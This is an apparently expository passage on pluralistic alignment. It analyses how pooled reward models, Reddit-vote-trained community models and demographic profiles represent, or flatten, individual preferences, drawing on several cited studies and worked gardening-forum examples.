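The pooled model has some protection against choosing an answer that every member likes less than another. Suppose that every member prefers answer a to answer b. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a higher reward always means a higher probability of winning, so each member picks a over any third answer c more often than they would pick b over c. The average of these probabilities over members is therefore higher for a, and a beats b directly. So a has the higher Borda count, and b cannot come first. This makes the Borda winner Pareto optimal among the answers compared, meaning that none of the others is better for everyone.

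Votes on separate features lack this protection because nobody votes on the whole answer. The slug answer with all three features won when members voted on its features one at a time, but it would lose every comparison with another answer and so have the lowest Borda count.

The protection covers only the answers in the comparisons, so if the generic model's answer was not among them, the pooled model's choice could be worse than the generic one for all ten gardeners. The protection also does not help a minority. The brief answer may be useless to the four, but no other answer is better for everyone as long as one of the six prefers the brief one to every alternative.

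Like the Borda result, the proof also assumes that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that Bradley–Terry training can then fail this basic test, producing a model that scores b above a even though every member prefers a. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which restates the theorem, the failure affects reward models that are weighted sums of features, under a wide class of training penalties that includes the standard one.

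*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the cause using an example with only one member. Suppose this member cares ten times as much about accuracy as about detail, and the developer limits the overall size of the weights on accuracy and detail. There are three answers. The first is much more detailed than the second and equally accurate. The third is very slightly less detailed than the second and very slightly more accurate. The member ranks the first answer highest, then the third, then the second.

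Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail, and fitting them reduces the penalty far more than fitting the third does. The model therefore puts nearly all its weight on detail and ranks the third answer last. With several members, no explicit limit on the weights is needed, because the members' disagreements limit them in much the same way.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. For weighted sums, they can restore the guarantee under idealised conditions by using comparisons whose differences are all the same size and cover all directions evenly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the learning algorithm instead, and reports fewer violations than standard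 training on both synthetic and real data.

These proofs rely on constructed cases, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it happens. Unanimity is also a weak standard for a large community. As Hollender and Kraiczy point out, the more people judge a pair, the less likely they are to all agree. A guarantee about unanimous preferences may therefore apply to very few pairs.

### Several acceptable answers reduced to one

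A member may gladly accept an answer that is not their favourite, but a forced choice between two answers cannot record this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers separately. The researchers drew topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to write prompts on matters such as religion, language and work. That model and two others each answered every prompt. Three participants, assigned at random, marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept all three answers or none.

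The final data cover 107 prompts and 963 judgements, 65 per cent of them favourable. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three raters. A procedure that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the other acceptable answers. For example, one prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business habits.

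The 79 per cent figure is no evidence that particular answers appeal to particular groups, because the high acceptance rate is enough to explain it. If every rater had accepted each answer at random with a probability of 65 per cent, at least two answers would have passed the same test on about 80 per cent of prompts. The result of the stricter test is also close to chance, with two or more answers accepted unanimously on 21 per cent of prompts, against an expected figure of about 18 per cent. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers had merit, but the paper presents only a few of these reasons, as illustrations.

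Chua and colleagues also report that one set of answers came first on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. The gap is partly due to ties. On 44 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, so the number of first places depends on the tie-breaking rule.

The study did not train a reward model, but one would give almost equal scores to two almost equally popular answers. The reduction to one answer happens mainly when the developer tunes the language model. At the optimum of the standard objective, a reward gap d multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by e^(d/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. On the original forum, the brief answer leads the full one by just 0.04. If the starting model writes both equally often and τ is 0.1, the tuned model writes the brief answer about 1.5 times as often as the full one.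 If τ is 0.01, it writes the brief answer about 50 times as often, even though the members were almost evenly split.

### Compromises that members accept

Separate ratings of this kind could show whether the medium answer is acceptable to both camps on the forum. If it is, the objection that nobody asked for it is much weaker. Work on consensus statements supports this reply. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues (2022) collected people's written opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that would win the highest expected approval from a group with differing views. Participants preferred its statements more than 70 per cent of the time over those of models that had only been given instructions, and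 more than 65 per cent of the time over the best human-written opinions.

The approval depended on whose opinions the model was given. When Bakker and colleagues silently left out some members of a group, those members were more likely to dissent from the statement. This model was given the opinions of the group it was writing for, whereas a pooled model has no information about who is asking.

A consensus statement also has to be a single text, because the group's purpose is to agree on it. A pinned guide on the gardening forum has to be a single text too, because all ten members will read it. A private answer about roses has only one reader, who gains nothing from its being acceptable to the other nine. A compromise may still be the best a pooled model can do for that reader, but a member-level model would not need to compromise.

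## Training on a community's votes

Most members record too few choices to train a model on, and training and running a separate model for each member is expensive. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) therefore recommends a model for each community, as a middle ground between one model for everybody and one for each person. Pooling members' choices helps average out the noise in individual behaviour. Treating members alike loses little if they largely share the group's values, as Lin and Wei assume.

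Kumar and colleagues also had privacy in mind when they trained the community-labelled model COMPO on Reddit votes, since a forum's vote totals reveal less about a person than that person's own votes would. But they warn that a model which links preferences to a subreddit may still let someone infer its users' beliefs. The model may also have learned from comments that their writers later deleted, and there may be no way to make it unlearn them.

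Reddit is a good place to look for shared norms, because members who are unhappy with a subreddit often start another on the same topic. Members seldom explain their votes, and most of the subreddits that Kumar and colleagues used have no written description, so the votes may be the best record of what these communities want.

### How upvotes become preference pairs

Reddit does not reveal how individual users voted. Kumar and colleagues took threads that began with a question, and used the question as a prompt and the direct replies as candidate answers. They paired two replies if the later one had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one and neither had more than five times as many sentences as the other. They required the preferred reply to be the later one because an earlier reply has longer to collect votes, so its lead may mean little. They took no more than five pairs from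 any thread.

These rules would hide the gardening forum's disagreement. If each of the ten gardeners upvoted only the answer they preferred, the brief answer would get six votes and the full one four, a ratio of 1.5, so the filter would drop the pair. A two-sentence answer paired with a four-paragraph one would probably fail the length rule too. The pairs that remain come from questions with lopsided voting.

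The final training set has 1,371,271 pairs from 187 subreddits in five subject areas. Subreddits on gender and sexuality supply just over half of the pairs, and the five history subreddits supply 2 per cent. The subreddit r/gardening contributed 1,950. Kumar and colleagues trained separate models for each subject area, all starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The prompt includes the subreddit's name as ordinary text, so the model can also draw on what it already associates with a name like r/Conservative.

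### What the community's name adds

Kumar and colleagues first trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name and counted how often each gave the higher score to the reply with more votes. They then used DPO to tune one language model with the names and one without. For each test question, they gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name and both models' answers and asked it to pick the answer that would get more upvotes there. Finally, they tested the model tuned with names by comparing its answers under the correct name with its answers under the name of a random subreddit from the same subject area.

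| Subject area | Reward-model accuracy without the name (%) | Reward-model accuracy with the name (%) | Win rate of the labelled model over the unlabelled one (%) | Win rate of a random name over the right one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

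Including the subreddit's name made the reward models only slightly more accurate. For the history subreddits, they predicted about eight more of the 714 test pairs correctly. Without the name, they already predicted the votes in roughly two thirds of cases, so most of what they could learn either holds across the subreddits in an area or is apparent from the question.

The win rates look more impressive. In one example, someone on r/Conservative asked for a news source that is right about 90 per cent of the time. The unlabelled model recommended CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC, among others, while the labelled model suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. The result with random names also shows that the labelled model responds to the particular name it receives, which is what a wrong-community control is meant to test.

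But the two models look much more alike when each is compared with a third, which Kumar and colleagues trained only to imitate well-received replies. In politics, the unlabelled model beat this imitator in 58.2 per cent of comparisons and the labelled model beat it in 59.9 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these figures imply that the labelled model should beat the unlabelled one about 52 per cent of the time, well below the 59.7 per cent in the table. The same calculation gives between 50 and 52 per cent in the other four areas. Perhaps the imitator's answers vary so much in general quality that a small difference in tone between the other two models seldom decides the comparison. In any case, a direct win rate of 60 per cent need not mean a large improvement.

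Kumar and colleagues suspected that the subreddit's name is redundant when the question already reveals the community. To check, they trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question alone. The labelled model was less likely to win where the classifier was more confident of the right subreddit, but the effect was small. When the classifier's probability for the right subreddit was ten times lower, the labelled model's odds of winning were about 5 per cent higher.

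Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, also found that classifiers do slightly better when trained on one community at a time. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half with scores in the top 5 per cent for their subreddit and half in the bottom 70 per cent, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one. The best classifier reached 0.73 when trained on all 15 subreddits together and an average of 0.74 when trained on each separately. Simpler classifiers gained between 0.01 and 0.04. Each separate classifier had only about a fifteenth of the data, so a comment from the same subreddit seems to be more useful for training than one from elsewhere.

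In the same study, adding the subreddit's name and description to the input of a fine-tuned language model raised its AUROC by 0.01. Adding the comment someone was replying to raised it by another 0.05.

Language models that weren't trained on votes did worse. The best of these, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when prompted with the community's description and the preceding comment. With the simplest prompts, models rejected more than 80 per cent of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-4o often dismissed short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort. The wording of the task may also explain part of the high rejection rate. The prompt asked whether a comment was in its community's top 5 per cent, but half of the test comments were in that group, so a model that followed the wording literally would accept too few.

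### Human judges and the assumption of homogeneity

Kumar and colleagues had human annotators compare the two models' answers to 239 questions from eight subreddits, with three judgements per question, or 717 in all. The annotators favoured the labelled model in 46.5 per cent of the judgements and the unlabelled one in 37.1 per cent, and called the rest ties. The lead of 9.4 points has a margin of error of about 9 points, by a rough calculation that allows for judgements of the same question not being independent. Some of the lead may reflect fluency, because annotators flagged 18.8 per cent of the unlabelled model's answers as gibberish or repetitive, against 14.2 per cent of the labelled model's.

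The labelled model did best on r/Conservative, where it led by 50.6 to 27.6 per cent, though on only 29 questions. The human results were mixed in the history subreddits, where GPT-4's ratings had shown the greatest benefit. The annotators' majority verdict matched GPT-4's choice 69.8 per cent of the time.

The annotators agreed only modestly. Fleiss's κ, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree, was 0.36. This probably overstates their agreement, because Kumar and colleagues recruited extra annotators for batches with low agreement and then kept the three who agreed most. Only 58 per cent of the annotators used the subreddit at least occasionally, including 13 per cent who used it daily. The others browsed it for five to ten minutes before they began.

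Kumar and colleagues' study depends on the assumption, which they state openly, that preferences within each community are homogeneous. They had to assume this because Reddit does not release individual votes. None of their results tests the assumption, because every figure is an average over one or more subreddits. A labelled model could achieve the same figures by pleasing two thirds of a subreddit's voters and annoying the rest. They warn that such models may marginalise members whose preferences differ from the majority's.

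### Predicting a community's vote shares

CommunityBench covers far more communities than COMPO. Lin and Wei assembled its 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities, so a typical community has only one or two items. Each item has a post and about four of its comments. The model being tested also receives a profile of the community, which GPT-4o wrote from the community's most upvoted posts and comments.

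The model has four tasks: to pick the comment the community liked best, to estimate how the votes were divided among the comments, to write a new reply in the community's style, and to identify which of several communities produced a given set of vote shares.

Lin and Wei tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3 was the best at picking the favourite, with 40 per cent right, where guessing among four comments would give 25 per cent. On vote shares, no model had a rank correlation with the true order above 0.17, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. DeepSeek-R1's predicted shares were the closest to the true shares overall, yet their rank correlation was 0.009. It may have given nearly equal shares to all the comments, which seldom produces a large error but gives little information about which ones voters preferred. Newer models may do better.

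Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, which Lin and Wei attribute to having less data about them. But small communities also cast fewer votes, so a handful of people can decide which comment counts as the favourite. Part of the drop may therefore occur because the answers treated as correct are less reliable.

The models scored much higher on identifying the community, and GPT-4o reached 84 per cent. Lin and Wei suspected that the models were relying on the text, so they repeated the task without the vote shares, the intended main clue. GPT-4o kept 92 per cent of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94 per cent. The models were mostly recognising a community by its topics and vocabulary, or perhaps recalling threads from their training data. High scores on this task are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what a community prefers.

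Reddit publishes a comment's net score, its upvotes minus its downvotes, but not the two counts. A score of 5 can mean 10 up and 5 down, or 100 up and 95 down. Lin and Wei estimate the counts from the comment's score and the proportion of upvotes on the post above it. If a post has 75 per cent upvotes and a comment on it has the same proportion, a score of 4 means 6 up and 2 down. They smooth these estimates with a prior based on the post's proportion, and divide each comment's expected upvotes by the total expected upvotes for all the comments in the item.

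Another comment under the same post might actually have 100 upvotes and 96 downvotes. Its score would also be 4, so it would get the same estimate. The method cannot distinguish a comment that split the community from one that hardly anybody noticed, the distinction that matters most for a study of disagreement among members.

**The entropy of the vote shares.** Entropy measures how evenly the votes are spread. It is 0 if one comment has all the votes and 2 bits if four comments have equal shares. Lin and Wei report a mean of 1.54 without giving the unit. It must be bits, because with an average of four comments the mean could not exceed 1.39 in nats, the other common unit. Four comments with 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent of the votes would have an entropy of about 1.54 bits.

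The figure of 1.54 neither confirms nor refutes the benchmark's premise that members of a community agree. It looks like a lot of disagreement, but a vote share is not the proportion of members who like a comment best, because members can upvote all four comments or none, and they cannot rank them. If all ten gardeners upvoted the answer at the top of the page, and three of them scrolled down and upvoted the next answer too, the shares would be 77 and 23 per cent without any disagreement. Lin and Wei also picked comments that differed in popularity and emotional tone, and discarded sets that did not differ enough, so their selection explains part of the spread.

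Lin and Wei also claim that training on communities helps a model predict individuals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on their community data and tested it on people's answers to social surveys. It predicted the answers better than a model given only each person's demographic details in its prompt. However, the two models differ both in whether they were fine-tuned and in whether they used community or individual data, so the gain might come from fine-tuning on any data. To show that the community is the better unit to train on, Lin and Wei would need to compare their model with one trained on individuals' own answers.

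### What a vote records

Many members hardly ever vote. *Consumers and Curators* (2017), a study of browsing and voting on Reddit, found that about half of users voted in less than 1 per cent of their interactions with the site. The study covered a year of clicks, page views and votes from 309 users, according to *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the platform. Of those users, 16 per cent accounted for more than half of the interactions.

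Voters do not always read what they vote on either. Users in the sample rated 41,540 posts, 73 per cent of them without first opening the content or the comments. Votes on comments may be better informed, because someone who votes on a comment has at least opened the thread.

Unequal participation can reverse a community's apparent preference. Suppose the four gardeners who want full answers vote on every question, while the six who prefer brief ones each vote on one question in three. On average, the full answer then gets four votes and the brief one two. The minority's favourite has the two-to-one lead that Kumar and colleagues require, so their filter would keep the pair. The training set would not show that most members prefer brief answers.

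Votes also depend on where a comment appears and on earlier votes. Goyal and colleagues say that visibility, timing and bandwagon effects can make a score reflect popularity more than quality. Kumar and colleagues require the later reply to win, which compensates for the extra time an earlier reply has had to collect votes. This doesn't help if the later reply happened to get a few quick votes and rose to the top of the page, where more people saw it.

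Voters partly reward replies that resemble the community's usual ones. Gerard and Volkova tested their density method on seven subreddits without giving it the votes. The method used popular and unpopular replies alike, and predicted that the more typical of two replies had won. It was right in 57 to 72 per cent of pairs, depending on the subreddit, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for a reward model trained on preference data. It was more accurate where the votes were more lopsided, so it gives the least guidance on questions that divide a community. On all questions, it favours members with typical tastes.

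### Personal liking and the community's norm

Members vote on replies as contributions to a public thread. They can upvote a reply because they enjoyed it or because they think the forum should reward replies like it, and these reasons can conflict. A reader of r/AskHistorians might upvote a long answer with sources, as the forum's rules encourage, but prefer three sentences when asking a chatbot the same question in private.

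Kumar and colleagues evaluated COMPO only against the community's norm. They told annotators to judge what the community would prefer, "not your personal preference", and to imagine a typical member if they found this difficult. GPT-4 made the same kind of prediction. This evaluation matches the training, since the model learned from votes and the judges predicted votes, but it doesn't show whether any member would prefer the labelled model's answers.

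Asking people which answer would get more upvotes can even make a divided community look unanimous. Suppose all ten gardeners have noticed that brief answers do well on their forum. All ten would predict more upvotes for the brief answer, including the four who find it useless, but they would split six to four on which answer they would rather receive. An annotator who disagrees with the others about upvotes has misjudged the forum, whereas disagreement about which answer they would rather receive is a real difference in taste. The κ of 0.36 therefore measures how well the annotators could predict a subreddit's votes, not how much its members' own preferences vary.

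The difference also affects what the model learns to write. On r/AskWomen, someone asked whether it is ever acceptable for a man to look for a rich woman to support him, and why this is so stigmatised. All three annotators preferred the labelled model's reply, a quip about the different names people give to men and women who do this. The quip might well collect upvotes, but it doesn't answer the question. The instructions also told annotators to treat factual mistakes as minor errors. Votes are reasonable training data for a model that will post on the forum, but members' judgements of answers to their own questions would be better for a private assistant.

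### Who is in the pool

Ali, Zhao and colleagues found in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) that changing the people whose pooled judgements a model learns from changes the model, even when the questions and answers stay the same. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related questions on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison.

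The men had rated answers as less toxic than the women had, and the model trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than the one trained on men's, by 3.5 percentage points. The models trained on liberals' ratings and on White participants' ratings each showed more emotional awareness than their counterparts, by a little under 5 points. These figures are averages over seven base models of different sizes. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time. However, nobody asked the participants whether they preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings.

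The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training lowered toxicity by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.158 when they kept only the majority's rating of each answer, and by 0.039 when they kept only answers on which all the raters agreed. The extra data from keeping every rating cannot fully explain these differences, because averaging each answer's ratings into one still lowered toxicity by 0.229. The minority's ratings evidently contained information that a majority vote discards.

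Reducing the five-point scale to a choice between toxic and not toxic also lowered the benefit, from 0.242 to 0.198, and an upvote is at least as coarse as that choice.

Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group with Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both women and men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore still pools the ratings of people who often disagree about the same answer.

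## What a member's group says about the member

Developers often use demographic labels instead of a person's own choices, because a user can state an age, a country and an occupation in a few seconds. A label is more informative about a member when the people who share it are more alike.

### The ecological fallacy

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) compares two kinds of correlation using the 1930 United States census. An individual correlation treats each person as a data point, while an ecological correlation treats each group, such as a state, as a data point and compares percentages. Across states, the percentages of residents who were born abroad and who were illiterate had a correlation of −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals, the correlation was +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely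 than others to be illiterate. Both figures are correct because immigrants had tended to settle in states where most other people could read.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds for the people in them. In an example from *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychological studies that compared nations, life satisfaction is lower in more religious nations (a correlation of −0.50), but meta-analyses of individuals find that more religious people tend to be more satisfied.

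A developer could make the same mistake by inferring members' preferences from their forum's average. Suppose forums with many professional gardeners tend to prefer brief answers. The professionals might like brevity, or they might want full answers on every forum while the amateurs on those forums visit only to ask quick questions. The developer can't tell which explanation is right from the forums' averages.

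### How much of the variance a label can remove

The variance of a preference is the average squared distance between people's preferences and the overall mean. If the people belong to groups, it splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the group means + average variance within the groups

If a model is given only a member's group, its best prediction by squared error is the group's mean. This accounts for the variance between groups but not the variance within them.

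Suppose the gardening forum has a sister forum for houseplants, also with ten members, where the proportions are reversed. Four of its members have a reward difference of +1.5 in favour of the brief answer, and six have a difference of −3. The forums' means are −0.3 and −1.2, and the mean of all twenty members is −0.75. Each forum's mean is 0.45 from the overall mean, so the variance between the forums is 0.2. The variance within each forum is 4.86. Only 4 per cent of the total therefore lies between the forums, although one has a majority for brief answers and the other has a majority for full ones. Without the label, the best guess misses a typical member by 2.25. With the label, it misses by 2.20. (The typical distance here is the square root of the average squared distance.)

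If a share b of the variance in a community's preferences lies between groups, a typical member's distance from their group's mean is √(1 − b) times their distance from the community's mean. If b is 10 per cent, the member is still 95 per cent as far from the group's mean as from the community's. To halve the distance, b would have to be 75 per cent.

A small share can still be useful when the model only has to choose between two answers. Guessing each forum's majority preference would be right for 12 of the 20 members and wrong for eight, four on each forum. Making the same guess for everybody would be right for 10.

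The share of variance that lies between groups also depends on what defines the groups. Sorting the twenty gardeners by taste would put all of it between groups, but the developer would have to know each member's taste first. People who choose a forum because they like its answers may resemble one another in taste more than people of the same age do. Demographic labels seem to separate people by taste much less well.

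Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used 43,402 ratings in which 971 people judged how polite an email was, how offensive a Reddit comment was or how intimate a tweet was. They rescaled the five-point ratings to run from 0 to 1, so each step is 0.25. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than annotators as a whole did, by 0.052 on average. No other racial or gender group differed from the overall average by more than that on any of the three tasks. The variance between these groups' averages is therefore at most 0.0027. If people's ratings of the same text typically lay one step from their mean, the total variance would be 0.0625, and differences between the groups would account for at most about 4 per cent of it.

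That estimate could miss differences on particular texts, because a group may rate some texts higher than other people do and some lower. A label may also help predict the spread of opinion but not its average. Occhipinti and colleagues describe a comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated. Both groups' mean rating was 0.375, but the men all chose the two options nearest to it, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. In this case, knowing that a rater is a woman would not improve a guess at her rating, but it would be a reason to trust the guess less.

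### Models exaggerate differences between groups

A language model may not even predict the group's average correctly. Occhipinti and colleagues asked 23 openly available models to predict the ratings, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. They measured how well each model's predicted spread of ratings matched the group's actual spread.

Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests. For models without it, a profile improved the match for every racial and gender group. For instruction-tuned models, a profile improved the match for White annotators and men but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators and women. The match fell most for Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness, by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. When told to answer as a Black annotator, these models raised their offensiveness ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times the real difference. When told to answer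 as a woman, they raised them by 0.039, although women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average.

The profiles mostly pushed ratings upwards, whatever the group. This made the predictions worse on offensiveness but better on politeness, where the models had started too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for the human raters. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed from the average. A profile can therefore improve a model's predictions for a group even if the model has learned nothing about that group.

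### Group labels and a person's own record

Attempts to train models on group labels have had little success. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used judgements from 5,002 people who had each labelled at least 20 online comments as toxic or not. Their basic model had one part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each person. They then inserted a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. In a control version, they assigned people to groups at random.

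The group layers did not produce a statistically significant improvement over either the basic model or the random groups. For women, the macro-F1 score, an average that gives the two classes equal weight, was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. The experiment used a small language model from 2019, and the comments were not specifically about those groups. It also tested only whether a group label adds anything to a person's own record. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can be a useful starting point for predictions about an individual.

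Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested labels on people without such a record. They combined five datasets, totalling 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict each rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

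When the test used new texts but familiar raters, the demographic details improved the predictions, and the identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. When the raters were new, the demographic details hardly helped.

To explain the difference, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination of details was unique with raters who shared theirs with others. The gain was mainly among those with a unique combination. The model had apparently used the combination to identify the rater and recall how that person rated things. This could easily happen on a forum of ten members, where almost any full profile would identify one person. A developer might then conclude that the model had learned how retired women like their gardening advice, when it had learned the preferences of the only retired woman on the forum.

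The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which including demographic details improved predictions of individual ratings, while including identification numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset and model design may explain the conflicting results.

In a study of people's wider values, their own answers were also a better guide than labels. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, trust and politics, into statements like "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 respondents, a model had to pick the statement that matched the person's answer to a question, without having seen that answer. The table gives results for the version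 that groups answers by general direction, where random guessing scores 45.4 per cent.

| Method | Information about the person | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | Demographic details | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50 of the person's other answers | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 200 of the person's other answers | 63.5 |
| The most common answer worldwide | None | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | Demographic details | 67.4 |
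| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | 200 of the person's other answers | 73.5 |

GPT-4o gained 5.5 points from the demographic details but still did worse than a rule that gives everybody the most common answer. Part of the gain may have come from moving towards answers that are popular everywhere. The comparison is cleaner for the trained models, because they had learned which answers are common during training. The trained model beat the majority rule by 2.4 points when given the demographic details and by 8.5 points when given the person's own answers.

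A person's answers don't help a model that cannot use them, though. When Jiang and colleagues kept the survey's finer answer options, GPT-4o got 40.7 per cent right with the person's demographic details but only 35.6 per cent with 200 of their answers. Choosing the most common answer was right 48.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make better use of the same information.

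### Demographic profiles and the pull towards the group's centre

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how a profile affects a model's answers about one person. The study used 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions. In the no-profile condition, a model had no information about the respondent, so it gave one set of answers for everybody. In the profile condition, it received the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the dialogue condition, it instead received a conversation about careers or investments between a chatbot and a simulated user with that profile.

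Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the respondent's own, averaged over respondents. To measure the loss of individuality, they defined a group's centre as its members' median answer to each question. The homogenisation rate is the share of respondents for whom the model's answers lie closer to the group's centre than the respondent's own answers do. For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group. That member's answers were closer to the centre about 50 per cent of the time, as expected by chance.

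| Model | Correlation, no profile | Correlation, profile | Correlation, dialogue | Homogenisation rate, profile (%) | Homogenisation rate, dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4 | 46.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
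| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2 | 71.7 |

The dialogue correlations are averages over the two conversation topics. Profiles raised the correlation for five of the seven models, and the homogenisation rate exceeded 50 per cent for six.

Zhong and colleagues then used a permutation test to check whether the pull towards the centre depended on respondents' groups. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For the five models that profiles had made more accurate, the rate with the real labels was higher than in at least 95 per cent of the shuffles, on all six attributes. They conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing individuals with group prototypes, which they call alignment by stereotyping.

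### Whether the homogenisation rate measures harm

A good predictor that had only the label would have a rate above 50 per cent. Its best guess is at or near the group's centre, and hardly any member's own answers to 55 questions are that close to the centre. A model that always gave the exact centre would have a rate of practically 100 per cent, even though its predictions would be the best anyone could make from the label alone.

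The human baseline is therefore a poor target. To match it, a model could answer as a randomly chosen member of the group would, but its average squared error would then be twice that of a model that always guessed the group's mean. On the original gardening forum, the error would rise from 4.86 to 9.72. Some pull towards the centre is reasonable even when a model has a little of the member's own data, because the member's answers are still uncertain.

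The permutation test is also inconclusive. It shows that the models' answers depended on the demographic details, but a model that correctly predicted every group's true centre would pass it too.

Another of Zhong and colleagues' measures comes closer to detecting stereotypes. It divides the distance between groups in the model's answers by the distance between the same groups in people's answers. A model that gave each group its true centre would score 1. When given profiles, five models scored above 1, including QwQ-32B with 1.77 and Qwen2.5-7B with 1.40, so they exaggerated the differences between groups, much as Occhipinti and colleagues' models did. Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case of harm in the study because the profile also lowered its correlation. GPT-5.1 scored 0.95, so it did not exaggerate on average, although its homogenisation rate was among the highest.

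A low homogenisation rate doesn't show that a model represents the individual accurately, because random answers would also lie far from the group's centre. When a dialogue replaced the profile, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent, but its correlation with the respondents' answers also fell, from 0.613 to 0.557. Both measures fell for DeepSeek-V3 too. Only Qwen2.5-7B became both less homogenised and clearly more accurate, and it still did slightly worse than with no information about the respondent.

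This may be because GPT-5 wrote the user's side of Zhong and colleagues' dialogues from the demographic profile and invented any further detail about the person. The conversations could move a model's answers away from the group's centre, but they contained no real evidence about the respondent that would move the answers in the right direction. With GPT-5.1, the rate on career topics stayed above 80 per cent after one or three exchanges and fell to 24 per cent after five. By then, the simulated user had written an average of 172 words, with most of the demographic information in the first message.

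Zhong and colleagues also tried 80 real conversations from PRISM. For three of the four models, the answers were significantly further from the group's centre after a real conversation than after a profile. Using real conversations avoids the problem of invented users, but the test measured only the distance from the centre, not whether the answers had moved closer to the person's own.

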